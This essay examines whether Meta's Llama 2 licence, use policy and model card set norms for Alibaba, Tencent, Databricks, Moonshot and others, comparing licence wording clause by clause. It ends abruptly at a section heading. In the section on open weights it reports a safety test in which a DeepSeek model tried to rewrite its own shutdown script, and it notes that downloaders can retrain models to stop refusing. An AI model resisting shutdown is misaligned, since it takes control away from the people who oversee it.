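# Did Meta's Llama releases set norms that other open-weight AI developers followed?

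## What Meta released with Llama 2, and what would count as following it

Llama is a family of large language models that Meta began releasing in February 2023. The second generation, Llama 2, came out on 18 July 2023. Anyone who accepted Meta's terms could download it, and all but the largest companies could build a commercial product on it without asking Meta for permission. The download came with a licence Meta had written itself, a list of forbidden uses, advice for developers and a long account of safety testing.

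Since Llama 2, other companies have published models for download, including Mistral in France, Google in the United States, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Some of their releases come with documents similar to Meta's. To judge whether these companies followed Meta, we need to know what Meta released and what would count as following it.

### Open weights and what a licence can still control

A language model is mostly a very large file of numbers. Training sets these numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Many commercial developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access to the model, which customers use by sending prompts and getting responses. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the licence restricts how they can be used.

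A developer that hosts its own model can watch for abuse, screen prompts and responses, close a customer's account or quickly replace the model with a corrected version. It can do none of this for a copy on someone else's machine. The person running that copy can leave out the screening, retrain the model until it stops refusing requests, and give the result to others. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a late-2026 test by the safety organisation Concordia AI, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. The test covers one behaviour in one model, but it gives some idea of the difference guardrails can make. They stay with the provider, so anyone who downloads weights like these gets the model without them unless they add their own filters.

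Meta had meant the first Llama for a select group of researchers and organisations, but copies soon leaked online. OpenUK's *Meta and Microsoft Unveil the Next Generation of ‘Llama’* (2023) recounts that Meta then filed takedown orders with GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models. A takedown can remove a copy from a website, but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded it.

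Developers are left with legal control, which they can exercise through a permissive or a custom licence. A permissive licence is a standard open-source text, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, that allows any use subject to light conditions such as keeping the copyright notice. A custom licence is one that a developer writes for its own models, with whatever conditions it chooses. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) is a custom licence. It binds anyone who clicks "I Accept" or uses the model, and it grants a free right to use, copy, modify and redistribute the model. If a user breaks the terms, Meta may end the agreement, and the user must then delete the model. Meta cannot delete it remotely, so it would have to find out about the breach and, if the user did not comply, go to court in California. Meta called the release "open source", but ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalogue of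 software licences, lists the licence as "Proprietary Free".

### The package of 18 July 2023

The announcement by Meta (2023) and the accompanying research paper by Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), *Llama 2*, together describe a package with these parts:

- The weights came in three sizes, of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each as a base model and as a version tuned for conversation, Llama 2-Chat. Meta also trained a 34-billion-parameter size but held it back for lack of time to red team it, that is, to have testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
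- The research paper covers training and has a long section on safety, including a comparison with other chat models on about 2,000 hostile prompts. Meta used the name "transparency schematic" for the part that discloses known problems and the steps taken against them.
- A model card, a summary sheet of the model's basic facts and intended uses, fills one page of the paper's appendix.
- The custom licence has, besides the usual grants and disclaimers, a user threshold that makes the very largest companies ask Meta for permission and an output clause against using Llama 2's text to improve rival language models.
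- An acceptable use policy, which the licence makes binding, lists forbidden uses. Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* groups them under four headings: breaking the law or violating others' rights, creating a risk of death or injury, deceiving people, and failing to tell end users about known dangers.
- A Responsible Use Guide advises developers on testing and safeguards for the products they build.
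- Code examples show how to apply basic safety checks to what goes into the model and what comes out.

The package did not include a safety classifier, a separate model that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Meta added one later, called Llama Guard. Around the time of the release, Meta also announced a research programme for academics and a contest for socially useful applications. Microsoft was its preferred partner for distribution, and the other distributors included Amazon and Hugging Face.

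Meta presented less of this as new than one might expect. Touvron and colleagues note that other developers had already red-teamed their language models, and Meta described the guide as a digest of practices that industry and researchers were already discussing. Touvron and colleagues also name earlier open releases, including BLOOM, OPT and Falcon. They claim a narrower contribution: they released a tuned chat model and explained the tuning in detail, so that others could reproduce it and work on its safety. They write that earlier open models could match closed models that had only been through basic training, but none could replace a finished product such as ChatGPT. The companies behind those products, they say, tuned them heavily to human preferences, at great cost and mostly out of public view.

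So the best candidate for a Meta invention is the combination of a capable chat model that was free for most commercial use, a written account of its safety work, and rules for using it. Each component needs to be checked separately.

Meta hoped to set a standard. Its announcement ends with the examples of React and PyTorch, two software tools that Meta's engineers had shared and that became industry standards. But programmers adopt PyTorch because it works and because their colleagues' code runs on it. An acceptable use policy would have to spread for a different reason, since developers don't need a rival's policy to make their own models run.

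### Who released what, and when

The table gives landmarks from the five developers, out of a much larger number of releases.

| Date | Developer | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Meta | Llama (restricted access, then leaked) |
| 18 July 2023 | Meta | Llama 2 |
| August 2023 | Alibaba | Qwen-7B |
| September 2023 | Mistral | Mistral 7B |
| November 2023 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek LLM |
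| February 2024 | Google | Gemma |
| 18 April 2024 | Meta | Llama 3, with Llama 3.1 in July |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 |
| March 2025 | Google | Gemma 3 |
| April 2025 | Meta | Llama 4 |
| April 2025 | Alibaba | Qwen3 |
| December 2025 | Mistral | Mistral Large 3 |
| 10 August 2026 | Meta | Muse Glimmer |
| 15 October 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark Open |
| October 2026 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 |

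Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek and Gemma models were all released within about seven months after Llama 2. Their developers could therefore have read Meta's documents before writing their own, although Alibaba, which develops Qwen, had only a few weeks. Google, which develops Gemma, had released the weights of research models such as T5 years earlier.

Meta has been less consistent than the table suggests. It continued the Llama line with Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and IBM's *Meta releases new Llama 3.1 models, including highly anticipated 405B parameter variant* presented Llama 3.1 as a step forward for both open and responsible AI. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) opens in almost the same words as the Llama 2 version. But Meta's next model, Muse Spark, was closed, which *Life After Llama* describes as a pivot away from the open-weights strategy.

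Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, as Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reported. Two months later it went back to a custom licence for a much larger model, Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, and mentions extra safety training because the weights are open. Meta is keeping a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, proprietary, according to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. By late 2026, Meta's approach varied too much between models for "following Meta" to mean a single practice.

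### When a shared practice is a norm

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes norms from behaviour that is merely common, though people often use "norm" for both. Its example of merely common behaviour is brushing one's teeth in the morning, which nearly everyone does but hardly anyone would stop doing if their neighbours stopped.

The entry sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's influential account, in which a person follows a norm because of two beliefs about other people. The first, an empirical expectation, is that others will behave this way. The second, a normative expectation, is that others think one ought to. The person prefers to conform only if they hold both beliefs.

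For AI companies, this gives a workable definition of a norm as a practice that developers adopt because they think others expect it of them. A company follows a norm if it publishes safety scores because it believes that open-weight developers generally do, and that researchers, rivals or officials would think less of it otherwise. It isn't following a norm if it publishes them only because they help it sell the model.

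Nobody outside a company can observe these beliefs directly, so a second account in the encyclopedia is useful. Geoffrey Brennan and three co-authors hold that norms exist to make people accountable to one another. People praise those who follow a norm and blame those who break it, and they do much of this in public.

A norm can hold even where few people visibly comply, so counting who does what will not show whether a norm exists. The entry's example is the Ik, whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied during a time of hunger. They hunted alone so that nobody could expect a share of the catch. They were evading a norm of sharing, which only made sense because the norm was still in force. An AI company could similarly evade a norm by keeping quiet about its tests, or by not releasing a model's weights at all.

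The entry also compares a system of norms to a grammar, because both grow out of many people's dealings with each other and nobody designs them. Meta could draft a licence and attach it to a model, but that alone could not make other companies feel bound to do the same.

### Four explanations and four tests

Suppose a rival released a model in 2024 with a list of forbidden uses much like Meta's. The rival may have copied Meta, or both companies may have drawn on an older source, such as OpenRAIL, a family of 2022 licences that allow free use and redistribution but forbid listed harms. They may also have written similar lists independently, since any lawyer for a company giving away a powerful model would think to forbid its use for fraud and weapons. Or the same law or kind of customer may have required both companies to include such a list.

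These histories leave different evidence. A company that copies another tends to keep arbitrary details, such as Llama 2's threshold of 700 million monthly users, which a rival would be unlikely to choose independently. If the two companies share an older source, each text should resemble that source at least as closely as it resembles the other. Independent work usually covers the same topics in a different order and in different words. A legal duty or a customer's demand tends to change what many companies do at about the same time, including those that never release their weights.

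Timing alone can mislead about whether one developer followed another, as two events from late 2026 show. On 15 October, Meta announced that Muse Spark Open had met the release thresholds in Meta's risk framework. Seven weeks later, DeepSeek published a policy that requires its strongest models to meet conditions before it opens their weights, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reported. Although DeepSeek acted after Meta, ChinaTechNews reports that its policy refers to red-line categories from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and that it appeared about a week after Concordia's shutdown test.

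Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, describe a Chinese proposal to make developers get approval before sharing frontier models abroad, with automatic approval for open-source technology, and an American order restricting DeepSeek in federal civilian procurement. They think the alarm over the Chinese proposal was overblown. Still, DeepSeek had more immediate reasons than Meta's example to write such a policy. Meta's example may have played some part, but these reports contain no evidence that it did.

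Four tests help to sort such cases. The simplest is whether Meta adopted the practice first. If it did not, Meta may have made the practice more popular but cannot be its origin. Even if Meta was first, other companies may have come to the practice independently.

The next test is whether the wording matches. Shared phrases, an unusual order of items or an unusual figure are the best evidence of copying that outsiders are likely to get. The comparison has to include older texts, or Meta will get credit for words it borrowed. This test also misses a company that takes the idea and has its lawyers write it in new words.

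Another test is whether the practice lasted. If a rival uses a clause for one model and drops it from the next, it probably never felt bound to include it. The test applies to Meta too. Meta released Muse Glimmer under a standard open-source licence, which showed that it did not consider a custom licence necessary for every open model.

The last test is whether developers who departed from the practice faced consequences, such as public criticism, lost users or a refusal by a distributor. This test comes closest to accountability in Brennan's sense. Sometimes people welcome a departure instead. The developer Simon Willison welcomed the change of licence in *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), calling Apache 2.0 "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". One blogger's opinion is weak evidence, but if many developers shared it, Meta's custom licence would be a practice that people tolerated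 rather than a norm.

Evidence of Meta's influence includes whether it adopted a practice first and whether other developers reused its wording. Whether the practice is a norm depends more on whether developers keep following it and what they give up to do so. Influence and a norm can each exist without the other. A rival might copy a clause from Meta word for word even though nobody cares whether it is there, and developers across the field might be firmly expected to follow a practice that Meta did nothing to establish.

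### Model cards as a hard case

Model cards predate Llama 2, so they are not one of Meta's contributions, even though Llama 2 had one and later open-weight models have them too. They are a good case for trying the tests because someone who began following the field in July 2023 could easily credit them to Meta.

The model card is several years older than Llama 2. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed it and was presented at a conference in January 2019. Eight of the nine authors gave Google addresses. They complained that the field had no standard way of documenting how a trained model performs, so its faults came to light only after it had hurt someone. In one of their examples, commercial facial recognition systems failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student.

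"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed that developers publish a record of one or two pages, with nine sections, for each model. The record identifies the model and its purpose, and explains how its makers measured performance and what might change it. It also describes the training and test data, gives the results, and ends with ethical questions and advice to users. Above all, developers were to break down results by group, such as age, sex or skin type, and by combinations of groups, because an average can look good while a model fails badly for darker-skinned women.

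In the appendix to the Llama 2 paper, Meta credits both Mitchell and colleagues' original model card proposal and Google's 2023 report on its PaLM 2 model. The Llama 2 card keeps several of the proposal's headings, including model details, intended use and training data, and adds one for hardware and software, which includes an estimate of carbon emissions. It refers readers to the body of the paper for test results, so the card itself lacks the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues cared most about. The proposal used "factors" to mean things that might change a model's performance, such as the group a person belongs to or the camera that took the picture, but the Llama 2 card lists the software and computing clusters Meta used under "Training Factors".

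Meta was therefore not the first, and the shared headings come from Google's researchers. Meta has continued the practice, publishing a card for Muse Spark Open in 2026. Cards also seem to matter somewhat to users, since *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 cards, found that they had a moderate effect on how often people download a model. The same study lists a writing tool and a guidebook from Hugging Face, which make it easy for anyone who uploads a model there to produce a card.

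Others were also calling for model cards. In the month Llama 2 was released, *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) compared the contents of such documentation with duties in the European Union's draft AI Act, including the duty to describe what a model can and cannot do. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) recommends that a card cover a model's evaluation, risks and mitigations, and requires the card itself to have an open licence.

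There may well be a norm of publishing model cards, with a mild penalty for developers who don't. Meta followed it early in the history of open chat models and may have helped sustain it. But a Mistral or Qwen model card is almost no evidence of Meta's influence, because its developer had many other reasons to write one. Stronger evidence would have to come from something peculiar to Llama 2's card. For example, its warning that testing "has not covered, nor could it cover all scenarios" could count if the same words appeared in a rival's card and in nothing older.

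## Commercial terms: user limits, training on outputs and required naming

Licences are a better test of Meta's influence than model cards. Companies usually publish their licences in full and date them, and lawyers tend to reuse existing wording. The Llama 2 licence also had some unusual commercial terms, and at least three other companies later used versions of them.

### The user threshold, the output clause and the notice

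A company had to ask Meta for a separate licence if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before Llama 2 came out. Meta could refuse at its sole discretion, and the company had no rights to use the model until Meta agreed. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the count includes people who use an online service and monthly customers for software or devices. Because only that one month counted, a start-up that took the licence in July 2023 and later grew to a billion users would have kept its rights.

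Meta kept the same limit for later Llama models. *The State of the Art Is Open*, an article on Llama 3.1, points out that the limit could force Meta's largest competitors to negotiate. Few other companies have that many users, but Tencent does through its messaging app WeChat, so it would have needed Meta's permission to use Llama 2.

The output clause addressed competition from models trained on Llama 2's outputs. Developers often train one model on another model's outputs because this is cheaper than paying people to write examples. Training a smaller model to imitate a larger one is called distillation. Meta forbade licensees to use Llama 2 or its outputs "to improve any other large language model", except Llama 2 itself and models derived from it. A company could fine-tune Llama 2 on Llama 2's answers, but it could not use those answers to train a language model of its own. The FAQ describes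 the ban more broadly, as covering any AI model, "LLM or otherwise", although the licence mentions only language models.

The attribution requirement was much lighter. Anyone who distributed copies of Llama 2 had to include a text file with a set sentence about the licence and Meta's copyright. The licence did not require anyone to show Meta's name to the users of a product.

Some of the terms in Meta's Llama license are older than Llama. The attribution notice and much of the disclaimer of warranty follow the wording of Apache 2.0, which dates from 2004. OpenAI's terms of use already barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Meta's output clause applied that idea to weights that anyone could download. The 700 million user figure seems to be Meta's own.

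### Meta's changes from Llama 3 to Llama 4

For Llama 3, Meta (2024) kept the threshold and the output ban and added two branding rules. Anyone who distributed the model, or a product that used it, had to "prominently display" the words "Built with Meta Llama 3" on a website, interface, blog post, about page or product documentation. Anyone who released another AI model created or improved with Llama 3 had to begin the model's name with "Llama 3". Because of the output ban, the naming rule applied mainly to fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.

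Meta removed the ban three months later, in the *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* (2024), released on 23 July. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2024) marked up the changes the next day in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*. Meta had also narrowed the range of products that needed the "Built with" label and dropped its own name from "Meta Llama". Mitchell thought this might be meant to make the project look less dominated by one vendor.

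In place of the ban, Meta extended the naming rule to models trained on Llama's outputs. In the FAQ's example, a developer uses Llama 3.1 to generate a synthetic dataset and trains a separate model on it. The developer must give that model a name like "Llama Xxxx" but does not have to add "Built with Llama", since the new model may contain no part of Llama.

Meta's announcement connected the change with synthetic data and distillation, and Willison welcomed it in *Introducing Llama 3.1*. The timing makes commercial sense because the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, needed a powerful server to run, and teaching smaller models was one of its more attractive uses. Still, a serious competitor would hardly want to put Meta's brand at the front of its own model's name, so the new rule may have deterred such a company almost as well as the ban.

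Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) and *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) have the same commercial terms, including a limit of 700 million monthly active users. The table shows what changed.

| Model | Licence date | Training other models on outputs | Display and naming | EU exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | Forbidden for language models | Notice file only | None |
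| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | Forbidden for language models | "Built with Meta Llama 3"; "Llama 3" first in the names of derived models | None |
| Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | Allowed if the new model's name starts with "Llama" | "Built with Llama" | None |
| Llama 3.2 | 25 September 2024 | As in Llama 3.1 | As in Llama 3.1 | Multimodal models |
| Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | As in Llama 3.1 | As in Llama 3.1 | Multimodal models |

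The European exclusion applies to multimodal models, which handle images, audio or video as well as text. Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model* quotes a Meta spokesperson, Kate McLaughlin, who blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Meta put the exclusion at the end of its acceptable use policies instead of in the licences. In the Llama 4 policy, Meta withholds the rights to multimodal models from people domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there, but makes an exception for end users of finished products.

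The FAQ shows how narrow this restriction is. An American company may build a product on a multimodal Llama model, sell it in the EU, and have staff in its EU office do some of the work. An EU company may not develop with the model, even if it is a subsidiary of the American one. An EU resident who works for the American company may use the model for the job but not for a private project. The restriction therefore falls almost entirely on European developers and has very little effect on European consumers.

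### Alibaba's licence, sixteen days after Meta's

Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen License Agreement*, dated 3 August 2023, is the licence for the first Qwen models, whose Chinese name is Tongyi Qianwen. Here are its main terms beside those of the Llama 2 licence.

| Subject | Meta, 18 July 2023 | Alibaba Cloud, 3 August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What users may do | "use, reproduce, distribute, copy, create derivative works of, and make modifications to" | The same words in the same order |
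| Where the notice goes | "within a 'Notice' text file distributed as a part of such copies" | The same words |
| Outputs | Not "to improve any other large language model (excluding Llama 2 or derivative works thereof)" | The same, with "Tongyi Qianwen" for "Llama 2" |
| User threshold | 700 million, across the company and its affiliates, in the month before release | 100 million, for a commercial product or service, with no fixed date |
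| Lawsuits | A licensee who sues over intellectual property in the model or its outputs loses the licence | The same |
| Harmful uses | A binding acceptable use policy | No such policy |
| Law and courts | California | China, with courts in Hangzhou |

The list of permitted acts is the best sign that the wording was copied. "Reproduce" and "copy" mean much the same thing, and "distribute" is oddly placed between them. Someone drafting independently would be unlikely to repeat that redundancy in the same order. The output clause is nearly as good a sign, because it matches down to the bracketed exception.

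Some of the overlap comes from an older license, Apache 2.0. Both companies took the idea of a notice in a text file from it, and the lawsuit clause is a broader version of one that Apache limits to patents. Alibaba also took material from Apache that Meta had left out, such as definitions of "Source" and "Object" forms and a duty to mark changed files. But Apache 2.0 has no output clause or user threshold, and its grant of rights is worded quite differently. Alibaba's lawyers seem to have worked from both Apache 2.0 and Meta's license.

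Meta's user threshold excluded a handful of companies that were already very large in July 2023. Alibaba Cloud set a much lower threshold, 100 million users, and did not tie it to the release date. A company whose product passed that number two years later would have had to ask for permission, so the threshold could affect successful customers as well as established rivals.

Alibaba also left out the acceptable use policy. It told users to comply with the law and warned them about Chinese and American export controls, but did not list harmful uses. Alibaba is the clearest early case of a company copying Llama 2's licence, and it copied the commercial terms without the safety terms.

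Thirteen months later, Alibaba changed its licence much as Meta had just changed its own. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement* (2024), which came with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, dates from 19 September, eight weeks after Llama 3.1. It no longer bans training other models on Qwen's outputs. Instead, anyone who uses Qwen or its "outputs or results" to "create, train, fine-tune, or improve" a model, and then releases that model, must display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in its documentation. Meta's naming rule uses nearly the same verbs and also applies only if the new model "is distributed or made available".

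Alibaba's version is less strict because it lets developers name their models as they please. The user threshold stayed at 100 million. A company that had simply copied a template once would have had no particular reason to make this change, so it seems more likely that someone at Alibaba was reading Meta's revisions.

These terms did not become permanent, though. Alibaba released other Qwen models under Apache 2.0, and in a July 2025 post collected in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*, Willison (2026) noted that all of that month's Qwen releases used it. Three months earlier, Willison had called Llama's licence a growing liability for Meta because developers could choose good models from competitors.

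### Databricks and Tencent

Databricks, an American data-management software company, released a model called DBRX in March 2024. Databricks (2024) reproduced Meta's threshold almost word for word, including the 700 million figure, the release-date rule and the exemption for people who receive the model inside a finished product. The output ban also has the same wording, and under the licence, disputes go to California courts.

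The Stack's report on the launch mentioned the ban and the threshold, and listed AT&T, Shell and Burberry among Databricks' customers. Databricks has no social network to protect from rivals. It may have wanted to stop the biggest cloud companies from reselling DBRX, but it would be very unlikely to choose 700 million independently as the limit for that purpose.

The Databricks licence also has two provisions that closely resemble ones in the OpenRAIL licences of 2022. Databricks reserves a right to "restrict (remotely or otherwise)" any use that breaks the agreement, and it asks users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. Like Alibaba, Databricks assembled its terms from several documents, but Databricks took the commercial ones from Meta.

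In China, Tencent used a similar licence for its Hunyuan models. The licence for its image generator Hunyuan Image 3.0 (Tencent, 2025) repeats Meta's sentence on the user limit but uses Alibaba's figure of 100 million. It counts users in the month before the "version release date" and leaves permission to exceed the limit to Tencent's "sole discretion".

Tencent also still banned training other models on its models' outputs in September 2025, more than a year after Meta had dropped its own ban, and extended the restriction from language models to "any other AI model". However, the ban exempts "Model Derivatives", which include models trained on Hunyuan's outputs to perform like Hunyuan. Tencent therefore seems to allow distillation as long as the new model remains under Tencent's terms.

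Unlike Meta, Tencent encourages but does not require developers to put its branding, "Powered by Tencent Hunyuan", on their products. Companies that offer a service based on the model must tell users who provides the service and that Tencent is not affiliated with the provider.

Tencent's territorial clause is much stricter than Meta's. The licence does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea, and nobody may use the model or display its outputs there. The use policy, last changed on 5 November 2024, has the same restriction, so Tencent had adopted it within six weeks of Llama 3.2's release. Tencent named two countries that Meta had not, used different wording and covered far more activity, which fits better with a company making its own judgement about legal risk than with one following Meta. Meta's example could still have prompted the clause, and Tencent gives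 no reason for it in the licence.

Tencent seems to have lifted the exclusion for at least one model, *Hy3*. By July 2026, a user in the EU had thanked the company on the model's Hugging Face page for "listening to the feedback and removing the EU license blocks", and a second user agreed. These are only users' comments about a single model. But if the first user was right about the feedback, Tencent dropped the exclusion because people complained, which suggests it was far from being a norm.

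### Kimi K3, Qwen3.8 and the cost of training

By 2026 the most restrictive new clauses were about revenue. They came largely from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company founded in 2023 that makes the Kimi models.

Moonshot's terms were mild at first. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence, but added that any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly active users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display "Kimi K2" prominently in its interface. Maffulli (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, raised the clause on a mailing list about open-source licensing. "Badgeware" is an older word for software whose licence requires companies to show its maker's name, so Moonshot could have got the idea without Llama.

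The licence for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* goes further. A company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially if it or an affiliate runs a "Model as a Service" business and the whole group's revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. The licence defines "Model as a Service" as letting others run or fine-tune a language model with "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data", as cloud companies do when they sell access to a model. It also keeps K2's display rule, with the same limits. Neither rule applies to purely internal use, or to anyone who reaches the model through Moonshot or one of its certified partners.

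The $20 million threshold applies to all of the group's revenue, including revenue unrelated to Kimi. Interconnected's *Kimi’s Tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it. On 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot published the weights, Willison found seven providers already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's prices. According to TNW's *Alibaba wants to charge the biggest users of its ‘open’ AI model*, Moonshot's agreements can require partners to pay up to 30% of revenue. The licence itself doesn't specify a percentage.

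Alibaba followed within weeks with Qwen3.8-Max, which the model card presents as Qwen's first open release in a class of model it had kept closed. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026) reports that hosting businesses and makers of "AI work assistants" need a separate licence if their total revenue exceeds $50 million over 12 months. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* adds that a product must credit the model once it has 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, the same limits Moonshot uses. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B came out under Apache 2.0.

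Later that August Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next under a stricter licence, the Qwen Community License 1.0. It requires any company that hosts models or sells an AI work assistant to get a separate licence, however small its revenue, unless the company uses the model only internally. Alibaba, which had borrowed from Meta's licence in 2023, took the definition of "Model as a Service" almost word for word from Moonshot's, including the phrase about "meaningful control" and an exception for businesses that only relay requests to someone else's servers.

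The licence also adds its own term on AI work assistants, which it defines as products mainly for coding or office work, such as Alibaba's Qoder and QwenWork. A shopping assistant does not count. The term is similar in purpose to Meta's user threshold, since it keeps direct competitors from building on the model without permission.

Moonshot's main clause deals with competition from companies that host its model, which was hardly a problem for Meta. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, and its licence let a cloud company with fewer than 700 million users sell access to Llama without paying anything. A company that depends on selling access to its own models has to compete with such hosts, which have no training costs to recover. Interconnected's explanation for the K3 clause is that Moonshot needed other hosts because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone who wanted the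 model, but it also wanted a share of what they earned. TNW gives a similar account of Alibaba's plans and points to a price war in which DeepSeek made a 75% discount permanent.

The French company Mistral had already set a revenue limit in December 2025, when it released its coding model Devstral 2 under a modified MIT licence. According to Willison, the licence gives no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Mistral, too, sells access to models, which suggests that the revenue limits come from these companies' business and would probably have appeared even if Meta had released Llama 2 under Apache 2.0.

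Charging hosts carries regulatory risks. Interconnected argues that the contracts expose Moonshot to American regulation. The US government might struggle to ban a free download, which courts could treat as a transfer of information, but it has clearer powers to block a commercial deal with a Chinese company. TNW's *Qwen4’s architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (2026) questions whether the Qwen community licence qualifies for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption. The exemption spares developers two documentation duties but is not meant for models that their makers monetise.

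Some users also disliked the change, and one discussion on the Flash-Next page is titled "Why isn't it Apache 2.0 licensed?" Investors may have been happier. Forkast reports that Alibaba's shares rose 7% in Hong Kong on the Qwen3.8-Max licence, though share prices move for many reasons. The users who objected seem to expect open-weight developers to use a standard licence, which Meta did not do with Llama.

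The new licences still contain traces of Meta's. Moonshot AI's limit of 100 million monthly users, which now triggers a display rule, is the number Alibaba substituted for Meta's 700 million in August 2023. Moonshot may have taken it from Alibaba or Tencent, or picked a round number. The warranty disclaimer in Moonshot's K3 licence is stronger evidence. It covers the software "and any output and results therefrom", words that Meta used in the Llama 2 licence and that appear in neither the MIT licence nor Apache 2.0. Databricks and Tencent had also reused them, so Moonshot's lawyers may not have taken them directly from Meta.

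## Rules against harmful use and where their wording came from

Alibaba copied the commercial terms of Llama 2's licence but left out the acceptable use policy. DeepSeek forbade harmful uses of its open-weight models in October 2023, and Google did the same for its own in February 2024. Both acted after Meta, but other developers had been attaching such rules to open models since 2022, so DeepSeek and Google had more than one template to choose from.

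### The BLOOM and Stable Diffusion licences

The idea that developers should forbid harmful uses in the licences for their AI systems came from researchers. Danish Contractor and seven co-authors proposed it in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020). Many organisations had already published ethical guidelines for AI, and a licence could turn some of these into terms that a court might enforce. Such a licence is usually called a Responsible AI License, or RAIL.

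BigScience, an international research project, wrote a licence for its multilingual language model BLOOM. The licence, dated 19 May 2022, forbids thirteen uses (BigScience, 2022). Users may not, for example, exploit minors, spread falsehoods to hurt people, impersonate others, or use the model to give medical advice or predict who will commit a crime.

Three months later the developers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, released it under *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), which BigScience describes as an adaptation of the BLOOM licence. It keeps eleven of the BLOOM licence's thirteen restrictions almost unchanged and drops the two on impersonation and on publishing machine-written text without saying so. Both licences belong to the OpenRAIL family.

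Both licences are meant to bind people who never deal with the original developer. Suppose a company downloads Stable Diffusion, retrains it to draw furniture and offers the result to others. The company may choose its own licence for the new model, but that licence must contain the eleven restrictions as an enforceable term. It must also tell recipients about the restrictions, give them a copy of the original licence and require its users to comply. Anyone who modifies the furniture model and passes it on has the same duties, so in principle the restrictions reach every later version. The restrictions also apply if the company keeps the model on its servers and only sells access.

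The duties in Stable Diffusion's licence also apply to models trained on its outputs to imitate it, because the licence defines these as derivatives. Developers may distil the model if they pass on the restrictions. A clause in Meta's Llama 2 licence forbade most such training.

Meta had included use restrictions in its licences before Llama 2. When BigScience explained the OpenRAIL name in 2022, it cited the licences of two recent Meta models, OPT-175B and SEER, as in effect RAILs, except that they allowed only research. With Llama 2, Meta applied use restrictions to a model that most companies could use commercially, as BigScience had already done with BLOOM.

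### What Meta forbade

The four headings of Llama 2's acceptable use policy are of very unequal length:

- **Breaking the law or violating others' rights.** Meta lists terrorism, child exploitation, human trafficking, harassment, malware and infringement of other people's rights. It also forbids discrimination in jobs, credit and housing, practising a profession without a licence, and handling sensitive personal data without the consents the law requires.
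- **Risking death or bodily harm.** Here Meta forbids uses related to the military, warfare, espionage, guns, illegal drugs and self-harm, and also the operation of critical infrastructure, transport technology and heavy machinery.
- **Deceiving people.** The examples include fraud, disinformation, defamation, spam, impersonation, fake reviews and passing off the model's output as human work.
- **Failing to tell end users about known dangers.** This heading has no further items. It applies to companies that build products on Llama 2.

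Many of the topics also appear in the BLOOM licence, but the order, the wording and some of the rules differ. BigScience banned medical advice outright, while Meta banned only the unlicensed practice of medicine, so a hospital could let its doctors use Llama 2. The 2022 licences do not mention armies, weapons or heavy machinery. Meta also did not require users to write the restrictions into every later licence, and had them promise not to "allow others to use" Llama 2 for the listed purposes.

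Some of Meta's rules are very broad. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024), a survey of 30 developers' policies, gives the example of a robotics company that uses Llama 2 to turn spoken instructions into robot commands. Meta could plausibly claim that this breaks its rule on heavy machinery, a term the policy does not define.

By the release of Llama 4 in April 2025, Meta had added bans on removing the model's safety measures and on using the model with third-party tools designed for unlawful purposes. The policy also gave an email address for reporting violations.

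### DeepSeek used the Stable Diffusion licence

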